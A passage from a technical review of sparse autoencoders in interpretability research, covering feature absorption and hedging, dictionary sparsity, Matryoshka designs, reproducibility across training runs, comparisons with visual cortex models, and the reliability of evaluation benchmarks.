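Dorrell derives a broader rule that in an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when a particular other latent is active. For example, a "Labrador" latent can't coexist with a "dog" latent that fires on every dog. Splitting satisfies the rule by replacing "dog" with separate breeds, and absorption does so by narrowing "dog" to dogs whose breed has no latent of its own. In a GPT-2 autoencoder, none of the 14 million pairs among 3,700 frequently active latents violated the rule on the kind of web text used for training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

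The absence of strict hierarchies in a dictionary is therefore not evidence that the network lacks them. Looser hierarchies can still appear in a trained dictionary. In their dictionaries for scientific abstracts, O'Neill and colleagues found what they call feature families, each with a common, broad latent and several rarer, narrower ones that often fire with it. Dorrell's rule allows this as long as the narrow latents sometimes fire alone.

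### The first-letter experiments

To find absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues used a property with a known correct answer, the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name first letters and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations. They then looked in each Gemma Scope dictionary for the latent that best matched each probe. No dictionary's latents did as well as the probes. The latents in very sparse dictionaries made few false detections but missed many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries missed fewer words but made more false detections.

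In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the latent that best detected words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could name its first letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. The cosine similarity between this latent's dictionary element and the probe's direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "begins with S" direction.

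When they set this latent to zero, the model's score for the correct letter fell by more than 6 relative to its average score for the other letters. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the latent's element and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the "short" latent had absorbed the information about the letter.

Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35% of the words that the probe classified correctly, and it was higher in wider and in sparser dictionaries. The effect of width makes sense, because a wider dictionary has more latents for individual words, and a dictionary without a latent for "short" has nothing to absorb the letter into. Shi and colleagues report the same trend from a benchmark of seven types of autoencoder. Increasing the number of latents from about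 4,000 to 65,000 improved reconstruction for all seven types and made absorption worse for six.

The exact rates are less certain because they depend on three thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand after inspecting examples. The measure also counts only cases where the main latent is completely silent and one other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption. It covers a single task and stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token.

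### Too few latents

A dictionary that is too narrow has a different problem, called hedging, in which a latent takes on part of a feature that has no latent of its own. The reconstruction error causes this, not the sparsity penalty.

Suppose that feature 1 has a latent, which fires with a coefficient of 1 whenever the feature is present. Feature 2 has a perpendicular direction w₂ and no latent. The fixed vector b_d can supply the average amount of feature 2 for inputs where the latent is silent. To minimise the squared error, the latent's element should add w₂ multiplied by

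c = P(feature 2 given feature 1) − P(feature 2 without feature 1)

If feature 2 occurs in 60% of inputs with feature 1 and 10% of those without it, c is 0.5, and the latent's element becomes w₁ + 0.5w₂. The value of c is zero if the features are independent and negative if they occur together less often than chance. Giving feature 2 its own latent removes the reason for mixing the two, so hedging should decrease as the dictionary grows, while absorption increases.

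Shi and colleagues caution that a mixed latent isn't necessarily a mistake, because networks themselves sometimes merge correlated features. The latent would then describe the network correctly, even though it doesn't match a person's list of features.

### Too few or too many active latents

Even a wide dictionary can hedge, mixing correlated features in its latents, if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) with five artificial features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another autoencoder at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away. If one feature was positively correlated with the other four, its direction also appeared in the latents for those four, with a minus sign if the correlation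 was negative instead.

In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were active on average. An L0 of 5 corrupted every latent, while an L0 of 18 left many correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct dictionary, so choosing between them by reconstruction error at that sparsity would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

For language models, nobody knows the true number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated it from how strongly dictionary elements overlap with arbitrary activations. Most elements should hardly overlap with a given activation, but elements that mix several features overlap with many activations. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B, this overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also most useful for classifying text near that L0. Because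 many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

That conclusion rests on indirect evidence, and there may be no single correct value. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to represent purer features while others seemed to mix more features together. The right L0 also depends on what the latents represent. In the example of colours and shapes, six basic latents need an L0 of 2, but nine latents for the combinations need an L0 of only 1. The experimenter decides which features are basic in a toy model, but in a language model, identifying them is part of the purpose of learning a dictionary.

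### Matryoshka dictionaries

Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka autoencoders in 2025 to keep general latents intact in large dictionaries. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls. The method puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries together, such as the first 2,000 latents, the first 8,000 and the full set. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, the loss contains

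Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where the sum runs over the chosen sizes. The early latents therefore have to reconstruct each activation without help from the later ones.

The example of "short" illustrates the effect on absorption when the "begins with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the second. The first group alone reconstructs "short" as (1 − δ)w₁, with a squared error of 1 + δ². For this word, absorption now adds δ² to the error and reduces the penalty by λδ. The best δ is therefore λ/2 instead of 1 (for λ < 2), so absorption is small when λ is small.

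In the benchmark Shi and colleagues describe, Matryoshka was the only type whose absorption did not get worse as the dictionary grew. At 65,000 latents it also had the best score on five of eight measures, although its reconstruction at a given sparsity was only average.

The first group is a small dictionary, however, so it is prone to hedging. With the probabilities from the absorption example, "short" makes up a fifth of S words, and the formula for hedging gives c = 0.2. On its own, the first group would therefore have the lowest error with some of the "short" direction mixed into its general latent, but reducing the full dictionary's error favours less mixing. Another limit, which Shi and colleagues point out, is that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance. Finding general latents in the early groups and specific ones in the later groups doesn't show that the network organises its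 features this way.

### Which of these effects should images show?

Most of these effects don't depend on concepts. Tiling requires a quantity that varies continuously, combined latents require parts that occur together, and hedging requires parts that are correlated. Photographs have all of these. For example, an element for a corner could replace two elements for edges and reduce the penalty, just as a latent for "blue square" does. This might explain some of the new patterns in very large image dictionaries, though that is only a guess.

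Absorption requires one feature to imply another that has its own direction. Orientation alone doesn't meet this requirement, because an edge at 30 degrees shares no general "edge" pattern with edges at all other angles. The edge patterns average to zero over the full circle of angles.

Scale may provide it, however. A sharp edge contains both coarse and fine detail, while a blurred edge contains only coarse detail, so fine detail along an edge implies coarse detail. As with "short", a dictionary can reduce the penalty by using one element for the complete sharp edge and another for coarse detail that is inactive when the edge is sharp. In the two-pixel example, d₁ is likewise inactive when d₃ already accounts for its part of the patch.

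The theory of V1 predicts that cells will be silent in this way, and nobody expects a cell to respond to every edge of a certain kind. In a language model, the silence is a problem because researchers name a latent and expect it to fire whenever the name applies. Language also has far more implications of this kind, since every breed implies "dog" and every dog implies "animal". Someone who uses a "dog" latent to find every mention of a dog could miss the breeds common enough to have their own latents.

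## Do repeated runs find the same dictionary?

Training starts from random numbers, so two runs with the same data and settings can learn different dictionaries. Some differences don't matter. The order of the elements is arbitrary, and if coefficients can be negative, reversing the sign of both an element and its coefficient changes nothing. Scale is also arbitrary unless the elements' lengths are fixed. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determines it apart from these freedoms. For the usual autoencoder with non-negative coefficients, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists only order and positive scaling as exact freedoms.

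### When the data determines the dictionary

Without a sparsity requirement, the data cannot determine a unique dictionary. For any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR with coefficients R⁻¹z produces the same data as D with coefficients z. Requiring sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because most choices of R turn sparse coefficients into dense ones.

The data must also contain enough different combinations of elements. Suppose two elements are active at a time, with coefficients of either sign. Each pair of elements spans a plane, and every data point lies in one of these planes. The plane of d₁ and d₂ meets the plane of d₁ and d₃ along the direction of d₁, so enough data determines that direction. If d₁ and d₂ occurred only with each other, the data would determine only their plane, and any two different directions in it would fit equally well.

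Finally, the elements must be different enough that no two sparse combinations give the same data point. Take the elements (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The point (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the sum of the first two, but also the sum of the last two. Both descriptions use two elements, so a rule that only limits the number of active elements doesn't determine which one to use.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that combines these conditions. Let n be the number of elements and k the number active at a time. There is a set of

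k × (number of ways to choose k elements from n)²

sparse combinations that settles the matter: if two dictionaries both satisfy the condition on differences and both reproduce the resulting data exactly, they are the same up to order and scaling. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, that is more than 10¹⁹⁰ data points. Much less data can be enough in practice. In a test with 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time, the formula gives about 940,000 points, but a TopK autoencoder recovered the directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 from 50,000. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends such guarantees to noisy data.

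Sparse autoencoders may violate all of these conditions. Their reconstructions are far from exact. Dictionaries that tile a curve contain many similar elements. Features in real text may be too dense or too dependent on each other. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* derives a closed-form solution in which autoencoders generally don't fully recover the true features unless they are extremely sparse. Dorrell shows that two features that are never off at the same time are unstable if their directions are similar, because merging them has little downside. Features are stable at any angle if each is sometimes off while the others vary over their full range.

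Even when there is a unique best dictionary, training may not find it, because the loss has many local optima, where no small change to the dictionary helps but a very different dictionary would do better. Dorrell proves that one can rewrite the problem so that it has no inferior local optima if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 elements for N data points, which is about 10¹⁷ elements for 500 million activations.

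More data solves only part of the problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that dictionaries trained on part of the data and on all of it converge as the data grows, assuming identifiability and successful optimisation. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared smaller runs with one trained on 500 million activations, matching both encoder and decoder directions one to one. The share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction at 5 million was already close to that of the full run, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the latents would recur.

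### How much do separate runs agree?

Most studies count two latents as a match if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In 768 dimensions this is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of 45 degrees.

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 Small dictionaries of equal size and found a match for 94% of latents. They compared only decoder directions and looked for the nearest one in the other dictionary, so several latents could have the same match.

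Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder row and once by decoder column. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42%, and two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

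Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2, so they could estimate how often each latent recurs. They matched latents across runs by nearest decoder direction, as Leask and colleagues did. They called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same matching rule with three runs on Pythia-70M and counted a latent as stable only if it had a match in both other runs.

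| Study | Dictionary | What counts as agreement | Share of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, ReLU with L1 penalty | Nearest decoder direction, one other run | 94% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, TopK, 32,000 latents | One-to-one, encoder and decoder agree, one other run | 42% |
| | Llama 3 8B, TopK, 131,000 latents | Same | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, TopK, 16,000 latents | Nearest decoder direction, average for one other run | 75% |
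| | Same | Same, in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| | GPT-2, ReLU with L1 penalty, 16,000 latents | Same | 81% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, TopK, 8,000 latents, 64 active | Nearest decoder direction, both of two other runs | 64% |
| | Same, 256 active | Same | 3% |

Requiring a match in nearly all runs, instead of one, lowers the figure for the same GPT-2 dictionaries from 75% to 52%. Pairing latents one to one matters much less. Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same matches that way, and Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring the encoders to match as well.

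Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. By the same rule and with about the same number of active latents, 81% of latents were stable with an L1 penalty but only 52% with TopK. The L1 autoencoder explained 83% of the variance, and the TopK one explained 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between runs with an L1 penalty, and less with larger dictionaries or more active latents. The 94% comes from a lenient rule, the more stable type of autoencoder and, as Paulo and Belrose point out, smaller dictionaries than theirs. The 3% is also misleading by itself, because only 21% of that dictionary's latents fired often enough to count as live. About 16% of the live latents were stable.

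Song and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders. This figure is the average cosine similarity between latents matched one-to-one, not the share of latents that match. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would count as matches under the usual threshold. They also found TopK more consistent than the standard autoencoder, contrary to the two studies above. Differences in the number of dead latents may explain part of this conflict, which remains unresolved.

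Matches at 0.7 seem to be real. Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fire and, with 64 active latents, found a median correlation of 0.90 between partners. The median correlation for the second-best match was at most 0.03.

### Which latents recur?

The unstable latents in GPT-2 contribute little to the reconstruction. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Word fragments were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11% for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

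It makes sense that useful latents recur, because misplacing a latent increases the error more if that latent removes a lot of it. But recurrence also depends on the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

Longer training reduces the problem without removing it. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

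Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents arise because different runs divide the same space in different ways. They tested this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. The runs tended to find the plane but divided it into different directions, as in the earlier example of a plane that contains only d₁ and d₂.

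In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also fit the unstable latents of other runs well. This supports the explanation, but the shared space is much less specific than a plane. By a measure of effective dimension, it takes up roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of a dictionary were more likely to recur across runs. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours was the best single predictor of whether it would recur. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, since training could divide a crowded region in many ways. They suggest that several latents gather where the network represents something important, while isolated latents more often arise by chance from the starting weights.

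### Agreement from a shared start

Two runs can also agree because they started from the same dictionary. Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders in 2025 to make dictionaries more stable. Each dictionary element must be a weighted average of data points, with a small deviation allowed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that the runs in the original comparison began with identical dictionaries, because the same clustering procedure supplied the starting points each time.

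Disagreement between runs is measured here by pairing dictionary elements one to one and averaging one minus their cosine similarity. On Pythia-160M, disagreement was 0.200 for ordinary TopK autoencoders with random starts and 0.170 for archetypal ones, which started from shared cluster centres. When the ordinary autoencoders started from the same centres, their disagreement fell to 0.112. When both types started randomly, the ordinary dictionaries were about twice as close together as the archetypal ones after 50 million tokens of training, by a similar measure based on nearest elements.

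These tests covered one layer of one language model and photographs from a single class, rabbits, so the constraint might still help elsewhere, but the original comparison can't show that it does. Gemma Scope has a similar problem. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that all its dictionaries started from the same random seed, which may have inflated an earlier estimate of how well latents match between neighbouring layers.

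### A proposal for identifiable autoencoders

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) tried to make dictionary learning theory apply to autoencoders. They point out that even identical dictionaries don't guarantee identical coefficients, for the same reason that the point (1.4, 1.4) had two descriptions, so they also measure how closely two runs agree on which latents are active for each input.

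Their design makes three changes to a TopK autoencoder. It allows negative coefficients, adds a penalty that pushes latents likely to be active together towards perpendicular directions, and in one version replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps modelled on an iterative search. The penalty serves a condition from compressed sensing, that the length of Dz should be close to the length of z. The usual theory demands this for every sparse z, which is impractical to check, while Nelson and colleagues demand it only for elements active on either of two observed inputs. They prove that if two autoencoders satisfy this, reconstruct the data well and see sufficiently varied combinations, their dictionaries and coefficients are nearly the same. (While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found one assumption about variety too weak and replaced it.)

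On artificial data with 4,096 random elements, the average similarity between matched elements rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.999 for the full design. The overlap in active latents (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either) rose from 0.11 to 0.997. But the comparison favours the full design because the artificial data allowed negative coefficients, which the TopK autoencoder couldn't produce. Allowing negative coefficients alone raised the similarity to 0.94.

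The gains on real activations were much smaller:

| Pythia-160M, 40 active latents | Average similarity of matched elements | Overlap in active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.80 | 0.38 |

An overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 of the 40 active latents agree, and 0.63 means about 31. On the image model DINOv2, the version with the penalty had the highest overlap, at 0.59 compared with 0.52 for TopK. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models but also the least agreement, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to training difficulties. The theorem describes when agreement is guaranteed, but no version yet comes close to that agreement on a real network.

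### Why interpretability needs more than the visual theory

The theory of V1 predicts the kind of pattern a dictionary will contain and doesn't need the same element to appear twice. Olshausen and Field compared the range of orientations, sizes and frequencies in their dictionary with the range in a population of cells. A second run that learned edges at slightly different positions and angles would support the theory equally well. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* notes that Gabor-like patterns, the kind the theory predicts, appear with many algorithms and many collections of natural images.

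Interpretability researchers name individual latents, trace their effects or change them to alter the model's behaviour. Song and colleagues argue that others can't replicate such work, or reuse the descriptions, if the latent disappears in the next run. Missing latents are also a problem for listing everything a model represents. Paulo and Belrose found latents with good descriptions but no counterpart in a second run, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Not finding a latent for a dangerous concept is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

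Recurrence doesn't prove that a latent is one of the network's own features either. All runs minimise the same loss, so they can share distortions. If the sparsity penalty favours one latent for "blue square" over separate ones for "blue" and "square", it does so in every run.

### Features shared between networks

Comparing dictionaries from different networks is harder because the networks' activation spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so cosine similarity between dictionary elements is meaningless. Researchers can instead compare when latents fire on the same text, or how whole sets of latents relate to one another. Lim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Lan and colleagues found similar spaces of latents in different language models, especially in the middle layers.

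A latent that recurs in networks with different designs and starting weights may reflect something that any network learns from similar data. But two latents that respond to the same word will fire together whatever the networks do with that word, so the comparison needs untrained networks as a control. Even a match that passes this control doesn't show that either network uses the feature.

Results can also depend on how similarity is measured. Lim and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues re-examined the idea that networks converge on a shared representation of the world. After calibration, most of the apparent convergence in overall similarity disappeared, but networks still agreed about which data points are close neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that one score for recurring neurons uses a baseline that can change with model size, so the lower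 share of recurring neurons in GPT-2 Medium than in GPT-2 Small may not be a real difference.

Two dictionaries trained on the same layer of the same network can disagree on more than half of their latents. A mismatch between dictionaries from two networks therefore doesn't prove that the networks represent different things. Agreement between networks has to be compared with agreement between runs on one network.

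## How is success measured?

Olshausen and Field could compare their dictionary with cells that physiologists had already recorded. Researchers can't make a similar comparison for a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model, because nobody has a list of the features the model uses. They have devised substitute measures, and much of their recent work checks whether those measures capture anything useful.

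### Comparing learned patterns with V1

The comparison usually begins by fitting each pattern with a Gabor function, a wave that fades away from its centre. With x running across the stripes and y along them, the function is

A exp(−x²/2σₓ² − y²/2σᵧ²) cos(2πfx + φ)

Here σₓ and σᵧ set the width and length of the pattern, f sets how closely the stripes are spaced, and φ sets whether a stripe or the border between two stripes falls at the centre. Fitting the function describes each dictionary element and each recorded receptive field with the same few numbers, so researchers can compare the spread of those numbers across the two populations.

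The product fσₓ says how many stripes fit into the pattern, and it also fixes the frequency bandwidth. Measured at half height, the bandwidth in octaves is

log₂((fσₓ + 0.187)/(fσₓ − 0.187))

The patterns in Olshausen and Field's dictionary had an average spatial-frequency bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with 1.5 octaves for typical simple cells. If both are modeled as Gabor functions, the product of spatial frequency and the envelope's standard deviation is 0.52 for the learned patterns and 0.39 for the cells, so the learned patterns had about 30% more stripes.

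Later comparisons found further mismatches. In 1998 Hans van Hateren and Arjen van der Schaaf compared simple cells in macaques with filters from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding filters whose outputs are as independent as possible. Bandwidth, orientation tuning, length and aspect ratio matched well. Preferred frequency did not, because nearly all the learned filters were close to the finest scale the pixels allowed, while real cells cover a wide range of scales. Dario Ringach reported in 2002 that ICA and sparse coding both predict receptive fields with more stripes than those of macaque cells. Neither method produced the receptive fields with little preference for orientation that are common in monkeys. In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer matched the variety of shapes much better by limiting the number of active units instead of their total activity, much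 as TopK does now.

More than one theory can produce a good match. Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021), in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model*, note that sparse coding and ICA both yield oriented filters resembling V1 simple cells. They compared the two methods in a model of V2, the next visual area. Both versions of the model used fixed Gabor filters in the early stages and differed only in the last stage, which had 800 units. Even with an outside standard, which method did better depended on the test. ICA was better for classifying images. Sparse coding came closer to the sensitivity to texture that brain scans had shown in V2, and it was better at filling in deleted parts of an image, provided that the sparsity was high.

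Physiologists have a right answer to compare their results with, but they can record only a sample of the cells in V1, and they cannot reset the connections there to random values and repeat the experiment. Interpretability researchers have no such answer, but they can record every activation in a network for as much text as they like and can randomise any part of the network.

### Scoring descriptions with a language model

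The most common substitute is automated interpretability, which tests whether a short description of a latent predicts when it fires. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give a typical recipe. They picked 200 live latents at random and collected up to 15 passages that made each one fire most strongly. GPT-4o-mini read these passages and wrote a description, such as "sentiment terms". The researchers then assembled 100 test passages for each latent, 50 on which it fired at various strengths and 50 random ones on which it didn't. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini, given only the description, judged for each passage whether the latent would fire. The score is the share of correct answers, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as

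(1/M) Σₘ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of passages, yₘ records whether the latent fired, and ŷₘ is the model's guess. Guessing at random gives 0.5.

Half of the test passages make the latent fire, far more than in ordinary text. Suppose a latent fires on one passage in 10,000, and its description fits all of those passages but also 2% of the others. The description would score 0.99, but in ordinary text only about one in 200 of the passages it fits would make the latent fire. Random negative examples also rarely include near misses. If a "dog" latent doesn't fire on Labradors, the description "dogs" still gets a high score unless a Labrador appears in the 50 random passages.

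The choice of positive examples also affects the scores. When Cunningham and colleagues tested descriptions only on randomly chosen text fragments, leaving out the ones that activated a latent most strongly, the scores fell significantly, though their latents still beat the baselines.

Automated scoring doesn't need a dictionary, so it also works on single neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied it to 100 neurons from a transformer trained with only a few neurons active at a time. They scored 0.866, compared with 0.565 for neurons in a small ordinary transformer and 0.667 for those in an ordinary one of the same width. The sparse training made the model perform worse, as Elhage and colleagues had expected. An ordinary transformer an eighth as wide reached the same loss, though its neurons scored only 0.605.

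### Eight measures that disagree

Sparse probing works in the other direction, from a concept to the latents. A researcher takes texts with known labels, such as positive and negative reviews, and finds the k latents whose average activity differs most between the two groups. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to tell the groups apart using only those k latents. With k = 1, high accuracy means that one latent tracks the concept well.

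*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight measures, including sparse probing and automated interpretability, to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five measures. The autoencoders were trained on activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with an average L0 between 20 and 1,000.

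| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a description predicts when a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents identify a labelled concept |
| Absorption | How often a general latent is silent on cases it should cover |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a thing and leaves other facts alone |
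| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents cures a classifier of a bias, such as using gender to guess profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier |

The rankings differ a great deal between metrics. With fewer than 100 latents active, BatchTopK recovered the most loss, Matryoshka came fifth of the seven types and the original ReLU design came last. Matryoshka came first on five other metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. However, the best sparse probing scores overall with k = 1 came from wide ReLU autoencoders with an L0 above 200, which is higher than most researchers use.

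The best sparsity also depends on the measure. Descriptions tend to work better at low L0, while RAVEL and TPP scores were better at values above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but do not combine the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Results also depend on the model. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR was absent in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts such as professions poorly.

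A researcher who wants to show that a new design is better can usually find a measure on which it scores better. Some measures don't even require a good dictionary, which makes this problem worse.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three controls that restricted what their autoencoders could learn. In the first, the dictionary elements were fixed random directions, so only the encoder learned. In the second, each element could change, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more. The third froze the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the dictionary.

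Ordinary training hardly moves the dictionary elements at first. After 5% of one training run, the autoencoder already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most elements were still close to their initial values.

The headline result is an automated interpretability score of 0.87 for the controls and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. The table gives more detail for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active on average, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. (For the frozen controls, it shows the variant that Korznikov and colleagues used in their main comparison.)

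| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Probing with five | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control matches the trained autoencoder on every metric. The frozen dictionary comes closest on probing, and the dictionary kept near its initial values does so on interpretability and RAVEL. In 30 comparisons across two models and several types of control, the fully trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance every time, but it was significantly better at probing with one latent in only 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

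The second control is also less random than its name suggests. An element with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction r can have the form

0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a random r is almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can choose u to match the feature and give the element a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it. Chance would give about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a fixed feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That is correct, but an element can learn a good deal about a feature without getting so close.

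A simpler explanation for the high interpretability scores is that they depend only on when a latent fires, not on the dictionary elements. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and in the first two controls it was trained freely. When the encoder's weights were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Automated interpretability scores therefore reflect learning in the encoder, but they are nearly useless as evidence that a latent's direction is right. Anyone who wants to use that direction to change the model needs other evidence.

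Sparse probing has a different weakness, which is that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one may track a concept reasonably well by luck. In *SAEBench*, a probe on single entries of the activation, without an autoencoder, scores 0.65, about the same as the frozen encoder.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the autoencoder. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each, they trained TopK autoencoders on the trained model, on the model before training, and on versions whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these versions kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors with which the model first represents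 each token.

The evaluation also needed a case in which the method should fail. The trained model therefore received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 latents per autoencoder, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that made the latent fire. In the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones, while a control designed to fail scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, in which scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

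A random network can produce describable latents because it still has structured input. If the input is a sparse sum x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which has the same sparse coefficients and merely a different dictionary. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in toy experiments a small random network preserved the sparse structure and may even have strengthened it. A latent that fires whenever the word "river" appears is easy to describe, and the network doesn't have to have learned anything about rivers.

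Heap and colleagues were able to separate trained models from random ones by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity is spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In trained models the average rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models it stayed low. Entropy is a crude guide to abstraction (the case designed to fail had high entropy throughout), but it is informative alongside the interpretability score. Agreement between runs is also informative, and Gerasimov and colleagues found it to be much lower for a GPT-2 with random weights.

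An average score of 0.9 therefore doesn't count as evidence of something the model learned until it is compared with the score for a random network. Autoencoders may still find more than single words in trained models.

### Testing the measures themselves

David Chanin, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, later audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He first tested repeatability by scoring one Gemma Scope autoencoder five times with different random seeds. He used the spread to estimate how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is probably real. This threshold was 0.016 for automated interpretability, 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent, and 0.083 for TPP with 50 deleted latents, where the score itself was only 0.094.

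Korznikov and colleagues found a gap of 0.03 between their trained and partly random autoencoders, which is larger than the noise level of 0.016. But they scored 200 latents in a single run, so the noise in their comparison may have been different.

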